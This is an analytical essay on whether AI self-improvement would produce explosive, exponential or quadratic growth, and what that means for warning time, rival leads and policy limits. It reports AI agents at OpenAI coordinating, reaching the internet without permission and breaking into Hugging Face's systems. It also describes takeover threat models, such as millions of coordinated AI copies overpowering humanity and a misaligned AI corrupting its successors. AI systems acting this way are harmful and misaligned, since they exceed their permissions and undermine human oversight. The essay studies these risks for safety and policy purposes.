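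But larger models may need larger experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10 when the analysis used the number of near-frontier experiments each company could run instead of its raw computing power. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Neither number deserves much weight, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing. Based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. The second calculation relies on the number of frontier experiments, and they admit that their assumption nearly amounts to assuming this number never changed.

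The disagreement about how large experiments need to be is more informative than the estimates. Eth and Davidson respond to the bottleneck argument by pointing out that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve, so the same hardware can run more of them. This helps a lot if small experiments are good enough, but not if experiments have to keep up with the frontier, because better algorithms also make the frontier training run larger by the same factor. A company that can learn what it needs from tests at a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many. If AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small tests, the ceiling would keep rising. Whitfill and Wu's condition doesn't account for this possibility.

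Training time is a separate obstacle, since each new generation of models may take months to train. Eth and Davidson think training runs could get shorter. But training times would have to fall rapidly towards zero for growth to be singular, so Ord, in Forethought's paper on growth dynamics, considers singular growth harder to achieve than economic models imply.

In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a longer list of things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data and of computing power to train or run models. AI might also become good at research without becoming good at much else. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these, and could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". In the model they wrote with seven other economists, the most uncertain link is how much a more capable AI speeds up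 the discovery of better algorithms.

### Efficiency and capability

Most of these models begin after AI has taken over all the research. Tadepalli's begins earlier, while people still do part of it, and distinguishes progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power produces on tasks that AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do.

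An intelligence explosion needs progress in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster, but the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own returns ratio, and the smaller of the two determines whether growth accelerates.

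Tadepalli's ratio is 1.07 for efficiency, as shown in the table, and 3.45 for capability. The capability ratio is based on METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and estimates, from the spread of task lengths, that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. If people were doing 10% of the research, one doubling would reduce their share to 4%.

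Surprisingly, efficiency is the more likely constraint, since it had the lower ratio in 80% of simulation runs. It is also the main source of uncertainty. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest, and published estimates of that progress differ by a factor of about ten. In the 51% of runs without an explosion, growth eventually became slower than exponential.

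The capability figure seems somewhat unreliable because it treats the length of a task as its difficulty. Deciding which experiment to run next might take an expert ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of programming. Tadepalli's model also covers only the computing power used to run AI researchers. A shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent an explosion even if both ratios were well above 1.

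### Two sceptical cases

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer and novelist Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback is much weaker, and that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest and that impressive AI statistics turn into much smaller gains in practice. He also thinks that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to avoid slowing down.

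Naam estimates the feedback loop's strength at 0.1 to 0.2, on a scale where 1 is enough to sustain the loop. That is far below every central figure in the table. Part of the gap may exist because he assesses the current loop, while the table's ratios describe research done entirely by AI. He also wrote in September, before METR published its findings about Anthropic. Naam says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

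He still expects progress to be incredibly rapid compared with almost any other technology. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, is agnostic about the intelligence explosion and unsure how much the debate matters in practice. He expects the AI of 2040 to "look godlike" either way.

Thorstad relies more on the history of research. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips are his closest comparison to AI. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more on labour and equipment. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves, whoever works on them.

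However, the standard model already includes diminishing returns, as β. They prevent acceleration only if they outweigh the growth of the workforce, and the chip example suggests that they might not. Over those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an r of about 5, higher than any of the estimates for AI software. Chip progress didn't become explosive because people, not chips, did the research, so the industry had to keep hiring.

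Moore's law also supports another part of Thorstad's case, that forty years of high returns don't guarantee high returns in the future. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser circuits are difficult to cool, and many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade if it hasn't already. Thorstad makes this objection to Chalmers, whose comparison of Turing with an average person comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Software doesn't face the same physical limits as chips, but nobody knows how much algorithms can still improve, and Thorstad notes that they could also be approaching the best achievable performance.

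Thorstad also argues that sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth is an extraordinary claim that deserves little credence without extraordinary evidence. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind use a lower standard of evidence to decide what to prepare for. They consider a runaway feedback loop plausible based on economic growth models, and they plan for it because it would leave very little time to react. Someone could accept both positions by giving an explosion a low probability and preparing for it anyway.

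The growth Thorstad calls extraordinary spans many orders of magnitude. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His argument is therefore little reassurance if a modest lead over humans would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Progress inside AI companies

The most direct evidence about the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October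 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capability index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was 1.4. Possible reasons for the difference are that earlier scores understated Anthropic's models and that its competitors tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

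Outsiders can't properly check METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted key evidence, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This would be the most useful finding for estimating r, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

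There are other explanations for the public data. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Coding agents were not good enough then to explain that increase. Each company has had one doubling, so Anthropic's may simply come from making the same change in training methods later. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by a smaller acceleration to 1.63 times the previous speed, also fits METR's graph well.

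If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

1. Capability depends on computing power as well as algorithms, so doubling overall progress takes algorithmic progress about two to three times as fast.
2. Algorithmic progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, its speed rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase four- to nine-fold.
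3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold by now.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated a gain of about twelvefold, a surprisingly good match. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. The same arithmetic implies that ten times the labour produces only twice the progress, and that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

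Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says that better models translated into research labour much more readily than he had expected. He says the doubling rules out the strongest bottleneck views, on which extra labour makes little difference without extra computing power, but not a bottleneck that appears somewhat later, which he always considered more plausible. He also allows that some of the speed-up came from progress getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning. He now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than he did before, but says it "could go either way".

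OpenAI's data show a sharper change that is even harder to interpret. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on its own code. It fell at a rate of about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards. gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up the initial stage of training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once.

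At the earlier rate, two years of stored-up progress would amount to only 0.044, compared with about 0.12 for nine months at the new rate. But if training really had stalled, the earlier rate was artificially low, so the comparison doesn't refute gw. The broader measures give some reason for caution. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, reports that two capability indices show no such break in trend. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

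### Why a speed-up leaves the long-run shape open

If METR is right that AI has doubled the pace of progress, then under the standard model this doubling could be either the start of an explosion or nearly all the effect AI will have on that pace.

If r is 0.5, each doubling of research labour yields half a doubling of efficiency. A human research workforce that doubles every year therefore doubles efficiency every two years. If AI then takes over the research and computing power also doubles every year, AI labour grows faster than the human workforce did, because it grows with both computing power and efficiency. Progress settles at a steady rate twice as fast as before, with AI labour doubling twice a year and efficiency doubling once a year.

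This is also the value of r in the model that gives quadratic growth when computing power is fixed, which has λ = 0.5 and β = 1. If r were 0.83, the pace would eventually settle at almost six times the human pace, while at 1.07 it would keep rising until something outside the model stopped it. Someone who had only seen the pace double could not tell which of these cases they were in. Extra computing power would also hide the difference, because the quadratic case looks exponential for as long as companies keep doubling their hardware.

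More years of data would narrow the range, though as Ord argues, growth rates measured over one period can't establish how growth will end. The most useful evidence would be whether progress, adjusted for growth in computing power, keeps speeding up after AI has taken over nearly all the research. That hasn't happened yet, and Anthropic says its systems can't yet design and develop their own successors without people, and that this outcome is not inevitable.

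The danger may not depend on whether progress keeps accelerating. Davidson estimates that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if it never accelerated further, and he doesn't think society could handle that pace.

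## How soon quadratic growth reaches a dangerous level

The danger threshold is the level of capability at which a self-improving system, or many copies of it, could overpower human institutions if it tried. Nobody knows how high that threshold is. When a system crosses it depends on the shape of the growth curve, the pace of growth, and how far below the threshold the system starts. Arguments from diminishing returns usually concern only the shape.

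### Near and distant thresholds

The table shows how many years capability takes to rise from 1 to various levels under dA/dt = kA^p. All four paths start at a growth rate of 100% a year, so k is 1.

| Level to reach | p = 0 (linear) | p = 1/2 (quadratic) | p = 1 (exponential) | p = 2 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 99 | 18 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
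| 1,000 | 999 | 61 | 6.9 | 0.999 |

These figures illustrate the equations and are not forecasts. Nobody has shown that AI capability grows at 100% a year on a scale that suits this equation, or that p stays constant as capability increases.

If the threshold is at 2, the shape of growth hardly matters. The slowest path reaches it six months after the fastest, and quadratic growth reaches it only seven weeks after exponential growth. The four paths start at the same speed, because 1 raised to any power is 1, and they diverge as the level rises. Quadratic growth reaches 10 two years after exponential growth, 100 more than thirteen years after, and 1,000 about 54 years after.

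So a proof that growth will be quadratic would show that the danger arrives between seven weeks and half a century later, depending on the threshold, which the proof doesn't establish. Someone who knows the current growth rate and believes that the threshold is less than a doubling away can mostly ignore the dispute about the shape of the growth curve.

### Shape is not speed

The computer scientist Ed Felten points out, in the Princeton CITP post that compares machine design to chess, that a savings account paying 1% interest grows exponentially without suddenly making its owner unimaginably rich. With continuous compounding, the account takes 69 years to double and about 460 years to grow a hundredfold. The quadratic path in the table grows a hundredfold in 18 years and stays ahead of the savings account for about 1,295 years, by which time both have grown roughly 420,000-fold.

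Felten also considers a much faster exponential, the growth of computing power. When he wrote in January 2018, computing power had been growing about 60% a year for decades, improving roughly ten-billion-fold in total, but its effect on society had been gradual. He thinks this is because people don't value computing power for its own sake, and turning it into health or happiness has sharply diminishing returns.

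This is good evidence that steep growth doesn't have to cause upheaval, but weaker evidence that it is safe. Danger comes from particular abilities, and growth can have mild effects for decades before one of them appears. For most of that period, cheaper computing did little to improve conversation between people and machines, but it eventually made large language models affordable to train.

If growth runs twice as fast, every time in the table halves. To reach a threshold as soon as the exponential path does, the quadratic path would have to start about 1.2 times as fast for a threshold of 2, 1.9 times as fast for 10 and 3.9 times as fast for 100. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled. For a threshold of 10, that doubling would matter more than whether growth is quadratic or exponential, because at twice the speed the quadratic path reaches 10 in about 2.2 years, slightly sooner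 than the exponential path at the original speed.

Ord gives a more extreme case in Forethought's paper on growth dynamics. Suppose that capability would follow a curve A(t) if humans did all the research, and that AI help changes this to A(10t). The curve keeps its shape, but each year brings as much progress as humans alone would make in ten. On the quadratic path, capability reaches 36 after one year instead of ten, and 100 after less than 22 months. Ord thinks this would introduce many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, even though the growth isn't explosive in the mathematical sense.

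A jump in pace of that size could come from the number of AI researchers alone. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten. The company has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and the estimate divides that by the 500,000 or so tokens that AI systems used on one benchmark for tasks of up to eight hours. It assumes that AI systems as good as top human researchers would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

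The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers, so even the low end of this range, two million, could be a thousandfold increase. If quadrupling the workforce doubles the speed of research, as in the economic model that produces quadratic growth, a thousandfold increase would make research about 32 times as fast. The quadratic path would then reach 100 in about seven months instead of 18 years.

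This estimate is probably too fast, because the calculation leaves no computing power for customers and ignores the experiments researchers need to run. Chan and colleagues also warn that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few percent a year. But the objection is about bottlenecks on speed, and showing that the curve is quadratic would not answer the worry.

### Why a faster pace is risky in itself

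*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought paper, applies a tenfold speed-up to the past century. If everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 had happened in the decade after 1925, people would have walked on the moon by mid-1929. About 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have taken 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

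If everything sped up equally, only the dates would change. Kennedy, for example, would think ten times as fast and reach the same decision. But people and their institutions don't speed up along with technology, so the paper offers a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. It concludes that human decisions would struggle to keep up, but not that faster progress would be worse overall.

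Ord makes the same point about AI, arguing that automated research would probably speed up new capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, deliberation inside the company or society's ability to respond. Chan and colleagues give an example from biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to make, distribute and administer a vaccine. They think computer security is more balanced, because attack and defence are both largely digital.

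Safety research may or may not keep pace with capabilities. Chan and colleagues accept that AI may accelerate it, and if it did keep pace, one of the main objections to rapid progress would be much weaker. Some safety work is very similar to other AI research and should speed up about as much. But people still have to decide whether to trust the results, and they still have to change the laws.

Ord also worries about the size of the jump between one model and its successor. Suppose a company releases a model every six months. On the original quadratic path, the first release is 56% more capable than the starting model. With progress ten times as fast, it is about twelve times as capable, so society cannot learn from the problems that models of intermediate ability would have caused. The company could keep the jumps small by releasing models ten times as often, but people would then have less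 than three weeks to study each one.

He also worries that a misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every later system it helps to build. This danger comes from the feedback loop and would exist at any speed, though slower progress would give people more time to detect the corruption.

### What a slower shape changes

The shape of growth still matters a good deal if the threshold is far away. On the quadratic path, the annual growth rate falls from 100% at the start to 17% by year ten. Later doublings therefore take much longer than early ones, the opposite of what happens in a singularity.

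One measure of the benefit is how much warning people would get. Suppose unmistakable signs of danger appear when a system is halfway to the threshold. The table shows how long people would then have, assuming the same starting rate as before.

| Danger threshold | Linear | Quadratic | Exponential | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 10 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 5 years | 22 months | 8 months | 5 weeks |
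| 100 | 50 years | 5.9 years | 8 months | 4 days |

Under quadratic growth, a higher threshold means a longer warning. Under exponential growth the warning is always one doubling time, and under hyperbolic growth a higher threshold means a shorter warning. The shape of growth therefore matters a lot to anyone who believes AI would have to become a hundred times as capable as it is now before it could overpower anyone, because the warning would be six years under quadratic growth and four days under hyperbolic growth.

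Quadratic growth does not guarantee a longer warning, because a faster pace can cancel the advantage. If quadratic growth were ten times as fast, the 5.9 years would shrink to seven months, which is less than the exponential path allows at the original speed. A warning is also useful only if people recognise it and act.

A recent case suggests that at least some people do. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that about 1,200 of its AI agents, which were supposed to complete security tests in isolation from one another, had coordinated, reached the internet without permission and broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. The damage was small, but Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned group of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a network of hijacked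 computers. He says that similar though less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic too.

Amodei's estimate covers one kind of attack, which is a much weaker claim than saying AI could overpower humanity. If he is right about the timing, the warning time for that attack is 6 to 12 months. Over such a short period, quadratic instead of exponential growth would add only weeks or a few months to the warning.

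Mistakes are also easier to correct under quadratic growth than under exponential or hyperbolic growth. Suppose a developer needs six months to find and fix a serious fault. Under exponential growth at the table's rate, the newest models are always 65% more capable by the time the fix is ready. Under quadratic growth, they are 16% more capable if the fault appeared at a level of 10, and only 5% more capable if it appeared at 100. A fix is more likely to work on a model that resembles the one it was designed for. This argument assumes that a small percentage gain in capability means a small change in behaviour, which isn't always true. Under hyperbolic growth, a system at level 10 would reach infinity in about five weeks, long before the fix was ready.

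Amodei's argument for slowing down relies on this kind of benefit. He says that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the problems of later models from the weak ones they had. They can learn a great deal from today's models, so he thinks that even an extra year or two before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. Slower growth from diminishing returns would provide extra time without a deliberate slowdown, but that time would help only if somebody used it.

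### Leads between rivals

The way capability grows also affects whether one company or country can dominate the rest. Suppose two projects follow the same quadratic path, with the second always one year behind. After the first year, the leader's capability is 2.25 and its rival's is 1, so the leader is more than twice as capable. After ten years, they are at 36 and 30.25, so the leader is only 19% ahead, although the absolute gap has widened from 1.25 to 5.75.

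With exponential growth, a one-year lead makes the leader 2.7 times as capable as the rival in every year. With p = 2, the same lead means the leader's capability reaches infinity just as the rival starts. Even with a lead of a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, the ratio between their capabilities keeps growing. The leader is 20% more capable than the rival when its own capability is 2, twice as capable when it reaches 10, and eleven times as capable when it reaches 100.

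The ratio probably matters more than the absolute gap when two projects compete directly, as in a chess match or a struggle between attackers and defenders. Quadratic growth makes it harder for one project to pull away in such a contest. But some advantages, such as the ability to break a particular defence, depend on reaching a fixed level first. A project with a one-year lead has that ability to itself for a year, whatever the shape of growth.

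How much further the leader gets during that year depends on the shape of the growth curve. If the important level is 10, the leader reaches 13.4 on the quadratic path by the time its rival reaches 10, and 27 on the exponential path. If the quadratic path runs ten times as fast and the rival is still a full year behind, the leader reaches about 67. Faster progress can therefore produce a commanding lead without any change in shape, which is why Ord thinks recursive self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

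In practice the lead would not stay constant. Rivals can copy published methods, hire staff or steal a model, and Chan and colleagues say that the spread of capabilities could help to preserve checks on power. But a leader that keeps its best model for its own research could get further ahead. Chan and colleagues also worry that a country that expects a competitor's modest lead to become decisive may threaten or attack that competitor before it does. Evidence that the relative gap would shrink might reduce the temptation to do so, if the countries involved believed it.

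### Policies aimed at the pace of growth

Chan and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Because this definition is based on speed, a single large jump in pace could meet it even if growth were quadratic afterwards.

Chan and colleagues' main numerical example does involve a shift to super-exponential growth. It assumes that AI has taken over all AI research, that returns to research stay well above 1, and that computing power and data don't become bottlenecks. Software quality initially doubles every 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at the original pace takes about five weeks. If the pattern continued, quality would become infinite less than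 two months later, though they say that real constraints make this impossible.

They are candid about how uncertain this is, partly because the estimates of returns to research may be too high. Still, they recommend that governments prepare now, because progress during an intelligence explosion would outrun normal policymaking. They set three priorities:

1. Obtain visibility into how far companies have automated AI research. Governments could require standard reports on the share of research that AI does, the pace of progress and any incidents, and could place independent evaluators inside companies.
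2. Develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. Options include safety requirements for continued development, limits on how much capabilities can increase in a given period, the means to pause particular research in data centres, and tools for checking whether rivals comply with an agreement.
3. Prepare society to adapt. This includes emergency plans, faster government decisions, legal safeguards against the abuse of AI by those in power, and better medical defences against engineered diseases.

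Reporting would help whatever shape the growth takes, since it could reveal that shape. The limits are more controversial. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one, and that delay itself does harm, for instance in medicine.

A bill in the US Congress would give the government the power to set such limits. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on November 19 (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, are sponsoring it with Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the discussion draft would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require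 companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the resources that go into developing new models. The centre could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although emergency powers to halt a model would come almost immediately. In 18 months, capability triples on the quadratic path in the first table and rises 4.5-fold on the exponential path.

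The effect of a rate limit depends on the shape of growth. Suppose a law capped capability gains at 10% a month, on some agreed measure. The quadratic path grows by about 8.5% in its first month and more slowly after that, and the exponential path grows by 8.7% every month, so neither would ever reach the limit. The limit would restrain the hyperbolic path from the second month, so that it reached 100 in about four years instead of just under one. Such a limit therefore protects well against an explosion in the strict sense, but it would not stop a system that climbs steadily towards the danger threshold.

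Another approach is to make developers wait before they use a new model to build the next one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own frontier models, and that Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days.

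A compulsory wait sets a minimum generation time. By Ord's theorem, this rules out singular growth if the wait covers every feedback loop that matters. It may not cover AI that improves only the software tools around an existing model.

The length of the wait strongly affects how fast the remaining growth can be. If each generation were 20% more capable than the last and the wait were the only delay, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year and make capability about 114 times greater. A 60-day wait would allow about a threefold gain, and a 90-day wait about a twofold one. Generations currently take much longer than two weeks because of training, so Anthropic's 14-day wait would probably make little difference until training became far quicker.

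A California bill introduced in December 2026 would combine a wait with other limits. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that from April 2027 the largest developers could spend only a certain percentage of their computing power on frontier AI research. They would also have to wait a set period after changing a model before using it to automate that research. The cap on computing power reduces k, the pace in the growth equation, and can slow growth of any shape. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors on it.

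Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, says the bill could also lead to absolute limits on capability. He endorses the bill, but says he would not have a year earlier, because he would have worried too much that the government would implement it badly or too aggressively. Of these measures, only an absolute limit could keep a slowly improving system below the danger threshold indefinitely. To set one, a regulator would need to know roughly where that threshold is.

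## Whether AI only modestly beyond humans could be deadly

If the danger threshold is only a little above human ability, growth of almost any shape will pass it, and the dispute over exponential growth loses much of its importance. The argument that the threshold is that low has four premises:

1. Some finite level of capability is enough to overpower human institutions.
2. That level is near human ability, once speed, copying and coordination count.
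3. Capability that keeps growing, on any ordinary curve, will reach that level.
4. Human defences will not rise as fast.

If all four are true, AI could become able to overpower people without a runaway explosion. Whether it would try depends on its goals.

The first premise is hard to deny. Human institutions contain finite numbers of people and machines, so some finite opponent could beat them. Humans also dominate other animals, even though extra neurons seem to bring diminishing returns. A star-nosed mole has nearly twice as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem twice as clever. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern notes that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's. Humans have reshaped the planet and driven many species extinct, though language, hands and a very long time presumably helped.

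The third premise holds for linear and quadratic growth, which have no ceiling, and fails if capability levels off below the threshold. A sceptic could reasonably put the ceiling at about the level of a brilliant person who remembers everything ever written. That ceiling would be reassuring about a single machine, but people can copy software, and a limit on how clever each copy gets doesn't limit what all the copies can do together.

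### Numbers instead of genius

The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, defends it in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. Karnofsky thinks the danger exists even without the overwhelming powers of strategy, hacking and manipulation that earlier writers such as Bostrom imagined a superintelligence would have. He assumes only that an AI can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do.

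Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so the resources used for training could then run many copies for a year. He estimates how many by dividing the computing used for training by the computing one copy needs for a year of work. Using figures from an earlier report by Cotra, he gets several hundred million copies for the first human-level system, which he supposes arrives around 2036. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

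Nobody can check Karnofsky's figure yet. Using a different method, Chan and colleagues estimated 20 million AI researchers for OpenAI, give or take a factor of ten. So Karnofsky's figure looks high for one company today, but not wildly so.

Large numbers alone might not be enough for AIs to overpower humanity, though. The United States has more than 300 million people, a large economy and nuclear weapons, but it could not overpower the rest of the world combined. A similar number of AIs would need advantages that a country lacks, such as a single shared purpose, very rapid growth in numbers, or control of systems that their opponents depend on.

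An online forum post, *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, focuses on those advantages. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) It describes a colony of human minds running as software. The copies could run fast, and they might coordinate extraordinarily well because they would all have the same values. Running many copies might also take much less computing power than training a smarter successor. The post concludes that an escaped human-level system could kill everyone even if the only route to smarter models were slow. It also describes the rival view that such systems would be a fairly safe source of data for alignment researchers.

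One commenter objected that a system equal to all of humanity combined, with perfect coordination, "is literally a superintelligence" rather than human-level AI. The commenter added that for decades computers might run human-level intelligence fifty times slower than a brain does, and that someone would probably pay to train such a system long before it could run at a decent speed.

The complaint about labels is fair, because "modestly beyond humans" describes each copy, and the group could be far beyond any human organization. But the argument depends only on the group being dangerous. Even at a fiftieth of human speed, 300 million copies would do as much work as six million people, although they would do very badly in any contest that required a quick reply. Today's systems, at least, are not slow in conversation. In the persuasion experiments described below, the AI answered with an average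 of 294 words after a delay of under a second, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

Other commenters argued about what history shows. One said that almost no ambitious, charismatic and methodical person has ever set out patiently to wipe out humanity, so the fact that nobody has done it is little comfort. Another replied that plenty of people have tried to wipe out some group, and very few succeeded. A third thought it more worrying that any had succeeded. The human cases they all relied on are a poor comparison for AI, because even the worst dictators needed millions of other people to cooperate.

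Coordination seems to me the least certain part of the second premise. Copies of one model can already coordinate to some extent, as the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did, but systems from different developers might not. In 80,000 Hours' 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would be problems of coordination. He still expected serious trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

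### Small gains that multiply

Each copy might also get somewhat better than a person without any feedback loop. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, divides self-improvement into four levels (hardware, learning, code and the system of goals) with about 30 sublevels, such as specialized chips or better ways of acquiring data. He expects diminishing returns on every one, but the gains might multiply. He argues that many small optimizations together could produce a mild form of superintelligence even if the improved system never used its new abilities to improve itself again.

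Suppose each of the 30 sublevels allows only a single gain of 10%. If all the gains multiply, the total is 1.1 to the 30th power, or about 17-fold. With gains of 5%, it is about fourfold. Improvement then stops completely, so there is no explosion, but the final level is well above the starting one.

The combined improvement depends on the gains being independent. Faster chips and more efficient code may relieve the same bottleneck, in which case doing both achieves little more than doing one. If only ten of the 30 gains were independent, the total at 10% each would be 2.6-fold. It is also unclear what the resulting number would measure, and Turchin himself warns against treating intelligence as a single quantity.

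Somebody also has to check that each change is an improvement. Turchin reports a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1% gain in performance takes more than 10,000 games, or about a day on a home computer. If each trial were a week-long project instead of a quick game, the same test would take more than 10,000 project-weeks, and an AI could finish it soon only by running thousands of projects at once.

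### What computational difficulty rules out

Some sceptics think the limits described by computational complexity theory prevent any machine from getting far ahead of people. For many important problems, the work needed to find a solution grows so steeply with the problem's size that slightly larger versions become infeasible for both brains and computers. On this view, even the best AI would solve slightly larger problems than people can, gain slightly more by doing so, and have a small effect on the world.

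In an essay that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, Naam considered the quadratic case, in which designing a mind takes work proportional to the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. Naam concluded that this was "not escape velocity".

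Gwern finds Naam's calculation odd, because an AI could always produce a successor 100% as intelligent as itself by copying itself. Naam also holds the computing budget fixed, whereas a capable AI could obtain more hardware. Gwern points out that nobody had made escape velocity a requirement. Good's argument requires only that improvement end somewhere above the human level, even if it slows down all the way there.

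The general reply is that complexity theory ignores constant factors, such as how long each step takes on a particular machine, so two systems can face the same steep curve and still be at very different points on it. If the work grows with the square of a problem's size, a hundred times as much computing power handles a problem ten times as large. But if the work doubles with every added item, even a thousand times as much computing power adds only about ten items, so the sceptic is right about exact solutions to such problems.

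Exact solutions to hard problems are often unnecessary. One standard hard problem is finding the shortest route through a set of cities. By 2007, according to Gwern, researchers had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Chess and Go are also very hard by the standards of complexity theory, and machines beat the best humans at both. Sometimes the hard problem can be avoided. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the US National Security Agency got around encryption in many ways, including stealing keys and tampering with equipment, without needing a breakthrough in the underlying mathematics.

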